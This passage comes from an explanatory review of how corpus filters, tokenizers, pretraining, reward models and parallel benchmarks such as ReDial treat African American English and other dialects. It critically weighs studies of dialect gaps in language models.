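This is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the documents all had a classifier probability of at least 0.8, and only about 30 per cent of the C4 texts in that range had any AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, a filter that correctly rejects keyword spam mislabelled as AAE will look biased against AAE. Second, the AAE documents were about a third shorter on average, and in the school newspapers doubling the length raised the quality score by 9 points. At that rate, length alone would give the standard documents an advantage of 5 or 6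 points on a GPT-3-style classifier.

Two of the three exceptions were filters that use Wikipedia as their example of good text. This is surprising if Wikipedia stands for formal standard prose, but topic may again explain it. In Lucy and colleagues' study, a Wikipedia classifier gave high scores to sites about music, and much of the AAE that researchers find on the web is about music.

In a second experiment, Deas and colleagues compared AAE from three sources: transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts the highest scores, even though the lyrics were about seven times as long. The filters therefore do not reject everyday AAE wholesale. However, the experiment included no standard English transcripts, so it cannot show whether AAE conversation scores worse than other conversation. Scoring the same text in both AAE and standard English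 with each filter would answer that question.

Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because the kind of AAE that filters are most likely to keep is rarely online. C4's numbers support this. Suppose AAE had made up 3.25 per cent of the 1.1 billion English pages, the generous baseline for its share of speakers. That would be about 36 million pages, but the classifier found only 447,032 among those that reached the blocklist. The earlier filters would have had to keep one AAE page in 80, while keeping more than one in three overall. Even if the classifier found only a fifth of the AAE, they would have kept just one in 16. It is much more likely that the web had far fewer than 36 million AAE pages to begin with.

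Strict quality filters can still greatly change what remains. In Deas and colleagues' counts, AAE's share of FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of its share of FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the educational classifier favours history and teaching and reduces the share of entertainment, so the loss of lyrics and lists of rappers probably explains much of the drop. Even so, the drop is much larger than the blocklist's reduction of a third.

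### When the identifier confuses neighbours

Language identification causes more trouble in multilingual corpora, where the identifier must choose between close relatives. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) tested eight identifiers on lines of web text in 109 varieties, labelled by native speakers. GlotLID, the identifier used for FineWeb2, scored 96.5 out of 100 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. The real figure could be lower, because the study used existing identifiers to find pages to label and so missed text that no identifier recognises.

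Part of the difficulty is that a line may have no single correct label. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. People have the same trouble with Arabic. In CommonLID, more than half of the conflicts between speakers who labeled the same line were over which kind of Arabic it was.

Text with the wrong language label can still reach the training set. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the text labeled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual corpus, was Serbian in Latin script. Training on the whole corpus would still include that Serbian. The paper's new language identifier also merges eight Arabic dialects into one Arabic label because it could not separate them reliably. This keeps the text but makes it impossible to count the dialects or give any of them extra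 weight.

Filtering removes a page when the language identifier's confidence score falls below a cutoff. Earlier corpora often used one cutoff for every language, such as 0.7 in mC4. Suppose pages in a dialect have a median score of 0.55 because the identifier splits its probability between the dialect and the standard. A cutoff of 0.7 then removes more than half of them. *FineWeb2* instead sets each cutoff one standard deviation below that language's median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the dialect's cutoff drops to 0.35 and most of its pages are kept.

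Fedorova and colleagues' language identifier has a "not-a-language" label, meant for computer code and garbled characters. In transcripts of parliamentary debates in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the text wrongly given this label was often highly colloquial speech with long run-on sentences. A corpus developer who discards everything with that label loses some real speech along with the code.

Stricter checking can increase the losses. To reduce errors, Fedorova and colleagues tried keeping a text only if their identifier and GlotLID agreed, and the developers of HPLT 4.0 adopted this rule. The rule gave the fewest false positives but removed 45 per cent of the samples of Venetian, a regional language of Italy. In a small test on Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two identifiers never agreed, so the rule would have discarded every user's text.

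Language identifiers can do better when they are built to tell specific varieties apart. General-purpose tools either ignore Romansh, which about 40,000 people in Switzerland speak, or treat it as one language. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes the six varieties of Romansh with 97 per cent accuracy on text similar to its training data. It may well be less accurate on unfamiliar web pages.

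### Losses across several filters

A page has to pass every filter to reach the training set. Suppose that each of two filters rejects 40 per cent of dialect pages and 10 per cent of standard pages (invented figures). The total lost from each group is the sum of the two filters' rejections minus the pages that both reject, so more pages survive when the filters reject more of the same pages.

| Pages that the two filters reject | Dialect pages kept | Standard pages kept | Dialect's survival relative to standard |
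| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the same pages | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
| Unrelated pages | 36% | 81% | 0.44 |
| Never the same page | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

In the middle row, the survival rates multiply, leaving 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the dialect text and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the standard text. Five such filters would reduce the ratio of dialect to standard text to about an eighth of its original value (0.67⁵). In the top row, the second filter changes nothing because the first has already removed everything it would reject. Testing each filter separately and multiplying the results will therefore overstate the loss of dialect text if the filters overlap.

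*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a set of simple rules and a perplexity filter removed 24 per cent of all tokens from NVIDIA's English corpus, and 18 per cent of the tokens on pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. If these removals were unrelated to the classifier's ratings, both figures would be 24 per cent. The overlap between the two kinds of filter is therefore small, and the share of text that survives both should be close to the product of the shares that survive each.

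Other pairs of filters overlap more. Lucy and colleagues compared the average scores that filters gave to 50 topics. The four language identifiers ranked the topics very similarly, with an average correlation of 0.87, but the correlation between a Wikipedia classifier and a Wikipedia perplexity filter was only 0.38. These correlations are based on topic averages rather than individual pages, and all the pages were mostly English. Fedorova and colleagues' results show that language identifiers agree much less on closely related varieties.

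Neither Lucy and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues ran their filters in sequence, so it is unknown how much AAE the filters remove together. Developers also score text with reward models after pretraining, and *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that some of these models penalise dialect in some tasks.

### Is the filtering worth it?

Common Crawl contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and pornography, and models generally learn faster when these are removed. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. The next best corpus needed 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found a similar benefit in German, where several passes over a small, strictly filtered set worked better than one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered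 set.

It is less clear how strict the filtering needs to be. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that the main benefit comes from removing bad text at scale, and that small "golden" sets lack the diversity needed for pretraining. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared filtered versions of Common Crawl with the unfiltered crawl and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. Su and colleagues kept four times as many unique tokens as DCLM, a strictly filtered corpus, and their model scored 53.0 on MMLU, against 53.4 for the model trained on DCLM. This suggests that developers can keep much more of the web with little loss in performance, although part of Su and colleagues' corpus was synthetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looser filtering.

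A dialect page may be kept and still have little influence on the trained model. Su and colleagues also had a model rewrite their lowest-rated pages in the style of Wikipedia, which produced 336 billion tokens. Any dialect page in that group now has a second version, presumably in standard English.

Using benchmark scores to justify a filter is also a problem. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter that deleted every AAE page could therefore look harmless, or even beneficial.

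The argument for removing offensive text is strongest where the text mocks the people who speak the dialect. Deas and colleagues' annotators found lower rates of inappropriate and stereotyped text after blocklist filtering, but they agreed so little on these labels that the size of the improvement is unclear. Many of the offensive texts that remained used asterisks or spellings such as "fuk", which the blocklist didn't match.

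The list was also a crude way to find sexual content. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held only 31 per cent of the documents. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. In a small sample of excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were sexual or offensive, but 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages were neither. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists at all. The filtering does not seem worth the loss of AAE text, since the list removed more than a third of an already tiny amount and still let through much of the content it was supposed to stop.

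Some developers now check for this kind of mistake. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a quality classifier that its developers tested on a small set of deliberately difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. Adding well-written pages in dialect to such a test would take little work.

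## How models encode and predict dialect text

Dialect text that survives filtering still passes through a tokenizer and several stages of training. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang of the University of Oxford examined how finished models handle matched texts in Standard American English (SAE) and other varieties at each of these stages. The texts came from three collections: tweets in African American English (AAE) with SAE versions written by people, passages that a program rewrote into five dialects using grammatical rules, and ReDial, a set of 1,200 reasoning questions in both SAE and AAE.

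If two texts mean the same thing, any difference in how a model handles them must come from the wording. Yang compared the meanings with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is identical, the average similarity was 0.92 for the tweets and above 0.98 for the rule-based rewrites, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. This rules out gross mistranslation, though the check could miss a changed tense. It also didn't cover ReDial, which most of the later tests use.

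### Tokens per word

A dialect spelling can raise fertility, the average number of tokens per word. A tokenizer may store "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and the apostrophe. "They are building it" would then have four tokens for four words, a fertility of 1, while "They buildin' it" would have five tokens for three words, a fertility of 1.67.

Yang ran seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, BERT and GPT-5, on tweets in African American English (AAE) and their Standard American English (SAE) versions. The AAE tweets needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word, which is about 5 per cent more if SAE needs 1.3 tokens per word.

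Yang compared total token counts for the rule-based rewrites. Appalachian English, AAE and Chicano English, a variety common among Mexican Americans, needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. But the total also depends on the number of words. "She a teacher" is one token shorter than "She is a teacher", although both can have a fertility of one token per word. The Indian and Singaporean rewrites are probably short because their rules leave out more words, so their low totals do not show that tokenizers suit these varieties better.

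Yang notes that this ranking loosely parallels household incomes in the United States, where Indian and Singaporean immigrants earn more than average and the other three groups earn less. With only five dialects, the parallel could easily be a coincidence. The number of words each set of rules deletes would explain the ranking more directly.

*Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a paper on non-standard language, describes how extra tokens make text more expensive to process and take up space in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can consider at once. An extra 5 per cent matters little for most uses, but the increase can be much larger for varieties with no settled spelling, because the tokenizer has few ready-made tokens for their words.

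### Taking away the tokenizer's splits

Every model in Yang's main ReDial test was less accurate on the AAE questions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. An obvious possible cause is that words in the two dialects are split unevenly into tokens. To test this, Yang split both versions of each question into single characters, so that neither dialect had the advantage of whole-word tokens. Nine models with 1 to 12 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then answered these questions with their weights unchanged. If uneven splitting caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk.

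The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. In 93 per cent of the question pairs, the models' next-token predictions were also more uncertain for African American English (AAE), whether the input was split into ordinary tokens or characters. The problem therefore seems to lie mostly in the learned weights.

The test doesn't fully remove the tokenizer's influence, because the models had learned from ordinary tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this way of splitting text and found that three models kept 62 to 91 per cent of their usual performance on it. Its evidence suggests that models interpret the characters as misspelled words. A model may be recovering the words it knows from the characters, along with whatever it learned about those words from unevenly split training text. Yang's result shows that the way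 text is split when a model reads it is not the main cause, but the tokenizer could still have had an effect during training.

Training models with different tokenizers avoids this problem. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) did so in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, using small models of 110 million weights. They varied the tokenizer's vocabulary size (the number of different tokens it can use) and tested the models on tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

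| Vocabulary size | Standard text | Text with typos | Dialect text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 79.7 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 79.4 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 79.6 |

As the vocabulary grew, the loss from typos doubled from 7 points to 14, while the loss from dialect stayed at about 2 points. Changing the text used to build the tokenizer didn't help with dialect either. The models lost 2.4 points on dialect text with a tokenizer built from tweets and 1.4 with one built from Wikipedia.

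This supports Yang's conclusion, at least for grammar. Wegmann and colleagues made their dialect text with rules that mostly change grammar and keep ordinary words, as in "How do I hire me an ethical hacker?" For a variety with many unfamiliar spellings, the typo column may be a better guide, and the tokenizer has a large effect on those results. For American and British spelling, though, the small difference in tokens did not predict which spellings models used in their answers.

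### How surprising dialect text is

Yang measured how well nine base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, predict text. The measure was the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the text and expressed in nats. All nine models had a higher loss on the AAE versions of the ReDial questions than on the standard English versions, by 0.56 nats on average.

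Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss difference of 0.56 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.56, or about 1.75. A model with a perplexity of 10 on an SAE question would typically have a perplexity of about 17.5 on the AAE version. Across the models, the loss gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, so perplexity was 1.6 to 1.9 times as high on the AAE versions.

Yang also calculated perplexity ratios for the five dialects in the rule-based rewrites, using a larger group of models.

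| Variety | Total tokens compared with SAE | Perplexity ratio to SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singaporean English | Fewer | 4.9 |
| Indian English | Fewer | 4.0 |
| AAE | More | 3.1 |
| Appalachian English | More | 2.1 |
| Chicano English | More | 1.5 |

The two varieties that need the fewest tokens are the hardest to predict. Part of the reason is that perplexity is averaged per token, so leaving out easy words raises it. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and a dialect version omits ten of them that the model would have predicted with near certainty. If the remaining tokens are no harder to predict, the perplexity rises to about 12.9, or 1.3 times the original. Omission therefore cannot account for most of a fourfold or fivefold difference.

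How surprising AAE is to a model also depends on the source of the text. The ratio for AAE was 3.1 on the rule-based rewrites and 2.9 on the tweets, but 1.65 on ReDial in this larger group of models. ReDial's reasoning questions contain many names, numbers and conditions that stay the same in both dialects, which probably reduces the difference.

Per-token perplexity can also understate how unusual a text is. When Yang capitalized every other letter of the SAE tweets, perplexity fell to 38% of its original value, although people rarely write that way. The likely reason is that the tokenizer splits such words into many small pieces, and the later pieces are easy to guess from the earlier ones. The effect should be small for AAE, because its fertility is close to that of SAE.

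### What happens after an AAE opening

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether reading AAE leads models to expect more of it. The study had Google's Gemini translate 17,479 AAE tweets into SAE, then cut each version into an opening and a continuation. After an AAE opening, all six open models tested, which had 14 to 70 billion weights, still gave the SAE continuation a lower perplexity than the AAE one. The low probability that models assign to AAE therefore seems not to come only from expecting SAE by default, since a few words of AAE should correct that expectation.

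In the study's held-out test, perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high for AAE continuations as for SAE ones. These ratios are probably inflated, because a machine wrote the SAE versions and machine-written text tends to be easy for models to predict. For tweets with SAE versions written by people, Yang's ratio was 2.9.

The models adapted to AAE openings, but usually not enough to choose AAE continuations more often than SAE ones, so the paper's conclusion that they fail to adapt is too strong. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 11 per cent of the time after an SAE opening and 39 per cent after an AAE opening. For the other five models, the increase was 12 to 30 percentage points. The exact percentages are not robust, since Gemma-3 chose AAE after an AAE opening 63 per cent of the time in the main audit but only 43 per cent in the held-out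 test.

The models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text, encode the text's dialect. Yang trained a simple classifier on these states, and it identified the dialect with at least 99 per cent accuracy for every model. This is not in itself evidence of bias, because a model needs to distinguish dialects to interpret habitual "be" correctly or to reply in the user's own dialect.

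The audit of the six models used this information to change their behaviour:

1. Give the model 7,000 pairs of openings, one in AAE and one in SAE.
2. Subtract the SAE hidden state from the AAE hidden state in each pair, and average the differences. The result is a direction that separates the two dialects.
3. While the model reads a new text, add a small amount of that direction to its hidden states at four layers.

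The models then chose AAE continuations after AAE openings 18 to 24 percentage points more often, while their choices after SAE openings changed by 3 points or less. The change required no further training, so the models must already have encoded enough about AAE to identify a suitable continuation. Prediction improved much less, with the perplexity of AAE text falling by only 4 to 13 per cent and most of the gap remaining.

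### Comparing what a model would learn

Yang's most striking result concerns training. When a model trains on a text, an algorithm calculates a gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The gradient determines the direction in which the next training step moves the weights. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, had compared gradients to find out when a model treats two texts as duplicates, and Yang applied their method to the ReDial questions:

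1. Calculate the gradient for the SAE version of a question.
2. Calculate it for the AAE version of the same question.
3. Measure the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Do the same for pairs of unrelated SAE questions, as a baseline.

Yang calculated the gradients but did not use them to train the models. The average similarity was 0.35 for SAE and AAE versions of the same question and 0.57 for unrelated SAE questions, although one would expect the two versions to be more alike. Averaged over models and tasks, the matched pairs scored 2.64 standard deviations below the baseline.

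Yang concludes that dialect content is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text, but the control tests suggest a simpler explanation. Yang also compared the SAE questions with damaged copies of the same questions.

| What each SAE question was compared with | Average gradient similarity |
| --- | --- |
| An unrelated SAE question | 0.57 |
| Itself with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
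| Itself with characters inserted at a 5% rate | 0.47 |
| Itself with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| Its AAE version | 0.35 |
| Itself with random capitals | 0.34 |
| Itself with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Changing only the capitalisation disturbed the gradient at least as much as dialect did, so the gradients in these models seem to depend heavily on surface form. Kazdan and colleagues had found the same in smaller and weaker models, where the gradient for a translated or oddly capitalised copy of a web page was often no more similar to the original's gradient than an unrelated page's was. The gradients for originals and copies became more alike as models grew more capable. Yang's largest model in this test had 12 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

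The baseline is also high for texts that are supposed to be unrelated. The SAE questions all come from one benchmark, they are written in the same careful style, and many share a format. Two SAE questions are therefore similar in surface form, and rewriting one in AAE partly removes that similarity.

A different gradient direction also does not mean that a model needs more AAE text than SAE text to reach the same level of performance. Showing that would require separate evidence. By Kazdan and colleagues' reasoning, two texts with nearly identical gradients are redundant, because the model learns little from the second that it did not learn from the first. The low similarity could then be a reason to include the AAE version in the training data, since the SAE version does not already cover what the model would learn from it.

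If two texts have gradients of equal size, a small training step on one lowers the loss on the other roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients. A similarity of 0.35 is positive, so training on an SAE question should also improve prediction of its AAE version, but by less than it improves prediction of an unrelated SAE question. This is consistent with the idea that a model can learn much of AAE from SAE, though the transfer is incomplete.

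Gradient similarity barely correlated with whether the models answered correctly. The correlation was −0.01 across all nine models and ranged from −0.13 to 0.19 within individual models. Yang takes this to mean that dialect distorts learning equally on easy and hard questions. The result could equally mean that the gradient comparison is largely unrelated to the accuracy gap.

Perplexity does not explain the gap either. Dropping 15 per cent of the characters from the ReDial questions raised their perplexity more than rewriting them in AAE did (a ratio of 2.1 compared with 1.65). Yet AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while none of the damaged or translated versions lowered it by more than 1.2. Either the models have a specific difficulty with AAE that these measures do not capture, or some of the AAE rewrites changed the questions slightly. A person rewriting a question can accidentally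 turn it into a different but sensible one, which a random typo is unlikely to do.

### Reward models

Dialect could also affect the scores that reward models give during post-training. Yang gave ten reward models the ReDial questions with their correct answers, changing only the dialect of the question. Eight of the ten showed a significant average preference for one dialect, though not all for the same one, and each of them favoured SAE on some tasks and AAE on others. Across all ten, programming questions scored higher in SAE, and logic and planning questions scored higher in AAE. The differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation for any task.

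In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a much more consistent bias in 17 reward models. They translated 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into AAE using rules for grammar and spelling. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored SAE answers higher on average than AAE answers, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

| | Yang | Mire and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
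| What changes dialect | The question | The answer, with the question held fixed |
| AAE text | Human rewrites of reasoning questions | Rule-based translations |
| Number of reward models | 10 | 17 |
| Result | Direction varies by task and model | All favour SAE answers |

These results are compatible, because a reward model can give almost the same scores whether a question is in AAE or SAE and still give lower scores to answers in AAE. The dialect of the answer matters more for training, which depends on how different answers to the same question compare. If wording a question in AAE adds 0.4 to the score of every possible answer, their ranking stays the same, and the added score doesn't affect what the model learns to write. Higher scores for SAE answers do change the ranking, which pushes the model towards replying in SAE.

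Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models still score the better answer higher when the prompt and both answers are in AAE. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was significant in 12. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly favoured a refusal in SAE, but in AAE it favoured an answer that gave out a PIN. Yang's design cannot detect this kind of error because it doesn't compare good answers with bad ones.

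The weak point of the Mire study is the quality of its translations. In an earlier test, AAE speakers rated the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and one of the translated answers contains "uploat" for "upload". A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes would score such text lower whatever the dialect. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, the overall preference for SAE disappeared: nine models significantly favoured AAE, six favoured SAE and two showed no clear preference. Those texts had no prompts and looked nothing like chatbot answers, so they are a poor test as well. The best test would use chatbot answers written or rewritten by AAE speakers.

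Yang also scored single tokens as complete answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?", using a method from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in SAE, such as "Calculate" and "regardless".

This is weak evidence that reward models favor dialect words. "Calculate" is an odd answer to that question in any variety. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) also found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens when scoring single-token answers, and Yang did not match the two groups of tokens for frequency. The test does show that any penalty on whole AAE answers need not come from low scores for individual words.

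### Which stage produces the gap

Yang found differences between dialects at every stage and concludes that the disadvantage accumulates, but the study did not show that each stage adds to it. Yang trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments therefore cannot identify when the disparities arise. A finished model reflects the combined effects of its tokenizer, pretraining text and post-training. The measurements also have different units, so 0.07 tokens per word cannot be added to 0.56 nats.

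The base models had no post-training, so the gap in loss must already exist by the end of pretraining. One possible cause is a shortage of AAE in the training corpus. AAE may also be harder to predict even for a model with plenty of examples, because writers can choose whether to include "is" and whether to spell a word "going" or "goin". It is harder to tell which stage of training produced the accuracy gap, since Yang measured it in models that had been through post-training.

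Reward models have the same problem, because developers build them on existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* followed one reward model built on Llama and one built on Gemma as they trained on the same preference data. The two began with different value biases, which faded as training went on. Reward models could inherit a dialect preference in the same way. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data behind their reward models and suggest that this partly explains the lower accuracy, but they did not train a model on data with more AAE.

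Yang comes closest to isolating the effect of a training stage with two reward models from the Allen Institute for AI. The one built on the base version of Llama 8B scored SAE questions 0.41 points higher than AAE questions, while the one built on the post-trained version scored SAE questions 0.19 points lower. Post-training may have reversed the preference, but this is only one pair of models.

Identifying the cause requires training models that differ in only one respect. Wegmann and colleagues trained small models that differed only in their tokenizer, each taking less than 15 hours on a graphics processor. An equivalent experiment for pretraining data would vary only the share of African American English and keep the tokenizer and the total amount of text fixed.

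## English tests that put the same question in two dialects

Researchers test whether dialect affects a model's answers by rewriting questions with known answers in another dialect and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. This is called a parallel test, and the difference in scores is called the dialect gap. The comparison is fair only if both versions have the same meaning and are equally clear, so most arguments about these tests concern the rewriting.

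### Who or what does the rewriting

For ReDial, the question set that Yang used, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 self-identified speakers of AAE to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing benchmarks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning (*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*). The rewriters had to make each question sound natural without changing its numbers, units, names or code. Another AAE speaker then checked the rewrites, people who do not speak AAE confirmed that they kept the essential information, and GPT-4o flagged possible changes of meaning for people to inspect.

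Rewriting by hand is expensive, so many larger tests use Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, built it from eWAVE, a database in which linguists rated how common 235 grammatical features are in varieties of English around the world. The program covers 189 of these features and 50 dialects:

1. A parser labels each word in a standard sentence with its part of speech and its grammatical role.
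2. Each rule looks for a construction that it can change, such as a form of "be" before a noun phrase.
3. If the construction is there, the program applies the rule every time for features that are obligatory in the dialect, 60 per cent of the time for moderately common ones and 30 per cent for rare ones.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "She is always studying". The rule that drops the verb "be" changes it to "She always studying", and the full set of AAE rules changes it to "She always be studying".

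Some researchers have a language model do the rewriting. *EnDive* (2025) uses GPT-4o, prompted with three example sentences per dialect. This is inexpensive but relies on one model's knowledge of a dialect to test another's. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had one model apply the linguists' rules one at a time and a second model check after each step that the meaning had not changed.

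### One question in both versions

One of the mathematics questions in ReDial is about a trip that costs $300.

| Standard English | AAE |
| --- | --- |
| "John is raising money for a school trip." | "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip." |
| The school "has decided to cover half the cost of the trip" | "they decided they gon' be coverin' half the trip cost" |
| "How much money is John missing if he has $50" | "How much money John be missin' if he got $50" |

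The school pays $150, so John must pay the other $150. He has $50, so he is $100 short. Both versions include every number and the word "half", and the dialect grammar doesn't change the arithmetic.

The wording of the instructions may reduce accuracy more than the wording of the question. The standard instructions are to "encode the final answer" between two tags, so that a program can find it. The AAE instructions are to "wrap it up" inside them, and they misspell "then" as "tehn". Lin and colleagues found that "up" was one of the five words or marks that best distinguished the AAE questions from the standard ones, along with "in", "gon", "gotta" and the apostrophe. GPT-4o tended to lose more accuracy on questions with more of these features, although the correlation was modest (0.32 in size). The correlation was slightly weaker (0.26) for a list of 12 well-known AAE features, such as "finna".

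The habitual "be" in "John be missin'" is also a little surprising, since John is short of money only once. Either speakers use the form more loosely than grammars indicate, or the rewriter was trying to make the question sound as much like AAE as possible. Someone applying a grammar rule would change much less, perhaps only dropping "is", and would leave "encode" as it was.

### The original ReDial results

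Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024, giving them the questions without extra advice. Average accuracy fell from 59.7 per cent on the standard questions to 52.9 per cent on the African American English ones. The drop was 6.9 percentage points in programming, 6.2 in mathematics, 5.8 in logic and 9.0 in planning. The paper's summary tables swap the headings for mathematics and logic, so these figures follow its detailed results. Only Llama-3-8B had no significant drop.

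The results vary widely by task. GPT-4o lost 11.6 points overall, and 9.3 of them came from planning, where its accuracy fell from 78 per cent in standard English to 31 per cent in AAE. When the prompt told GPT-4o to reason step by step, the planning gap shrank from 47 points to 10. GPT-4o seems to have understood most of the AAE planning questions but been less likely to work through them properly unless told to. Llama-3.1-70B had the opposite result on one set of mathematics problems, scoring 68 per cent in standard English and 92 per cent in AAE. Better understanding of AAE would not explain a 24-point advantage, so the wording must have changed how the model went about answering. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reduces this problem by telling models to explain their answer in Standard American English first, whatever the dialect of the question.

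Some of the programming errors are also failures to follow instructions. ReDial's prompts specify a function name, but GPT-4o sometimes treated the AAE wording as a general remark about writing a function rather than a requirement to use that name. An automatic test that calls the function by name will then fail the code even if its logic is correct.

At least one of the errors that Lin and colleagues describe may be the rewriter's fault. In one question, a man sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. The AAE version adds that on Sunday he sold "15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday, which Lin and colleagues count as an error. But that is the natural reading, and it contradicts the first statement. The rewriter probably should have written that he sold 15 boxes.

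A more general problem is that ReDial changes register as well as dialect. The standard questions are in the formal style of an exam, while the AAE ones have openings such as "Bet, so here's whatsup". Very informal English can still be standard, as Trudgill's example of the knackered old man shows. Lin and colleagues did not include a casual version in standard English ("OK, so here's the deal"), so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from AAE and how much from informality. Misspelling alone is a less likely explanation, since typos lowered the larger models' accuracy less than AAE did.

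Telling a model to translate the question into standard English before answering raised its scores on both versions, but its score on the AAE version stayed below its original score on the standard version. The responses also became longer, so AAE speakers would pay more than standard English speakers and still get worse answers.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

Yang reran ReDial in 2026 with newer models. The table compares GPT-5.5, the strongest GPT model in the rerun, with two models from the original study. Each cell gives accuracy in standard English, then in AAE. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 were instructed to reason step by step, which o1 does by default.

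| Task | GPT-4o (2024) | o1 (2024) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | 77.1 → 76.1 | 81.8 → 82.5 | 93.6 → 90.4 |
| Mathematics | 95.0 → 92.0 | 94.7 → 92.3 | 94.0 → 92.0 |
| Logic | 81.5 → 77.1 | 87.8 → 81.5 | 80.4 → 76.8 |
| Planning | 76.2 → 66.2 | 94.2 → 92.5 | 96.4 → 92.9 |
| All | 82.6 → 78.4 | 89.2 → 86.6 | 91.1 → 88.0 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the gap between standard English and AAE narrowed from 10 points to 3.5 in planning and by about a point in mathematics and logic, but widened from 1 point to 3.2 in programming. Overall, GPT-5.5 has a gap of 3.1 points, which is no improvement on o1's 2.6. GPT-5.5 makes 35 per cent more mistakes in AAE than in standard English, while o1 made 24 per cent more.

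These comparisons are rough. Yang corrected some questions, changed the instructions and made the planning task harder by requiring answers in seconds. Each task has only 225 to 362 questions, so one percentage point is just two to four questions, and results for single tasks are noisy. Qwen-3 8B, for example, scored 5.8 points higher on planning in AAE. Still, the strongest models no longer show the large drops of 2024, though a gap of about 3 points has persisted.

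Better models may never close those last 3 points. On about 1,200 questions, a gap of 3.1 points is a net difference of only 37. If 3 per cent of the AAE versions contain a slip like the extra "more" in the bakery question, even a perfect model would lose about that much. Errors did get through the original checks. Yang found several questions in which ReDial's editing had replaced an ordinary word with a function name, turning a number "sequence" into a "python_function". AAE speakers could reread the questions that GPT-5.5 gets right only in standard English to find out how much of the gap comes from such errors.

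### Multiple-choice questions rewritten by rule

Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert the questions in three large multiple-choice benchmarks into six dialects. The benchmarks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (school science) and the MMLU exam. They left the answer options and any supporting passage in Standard American English.

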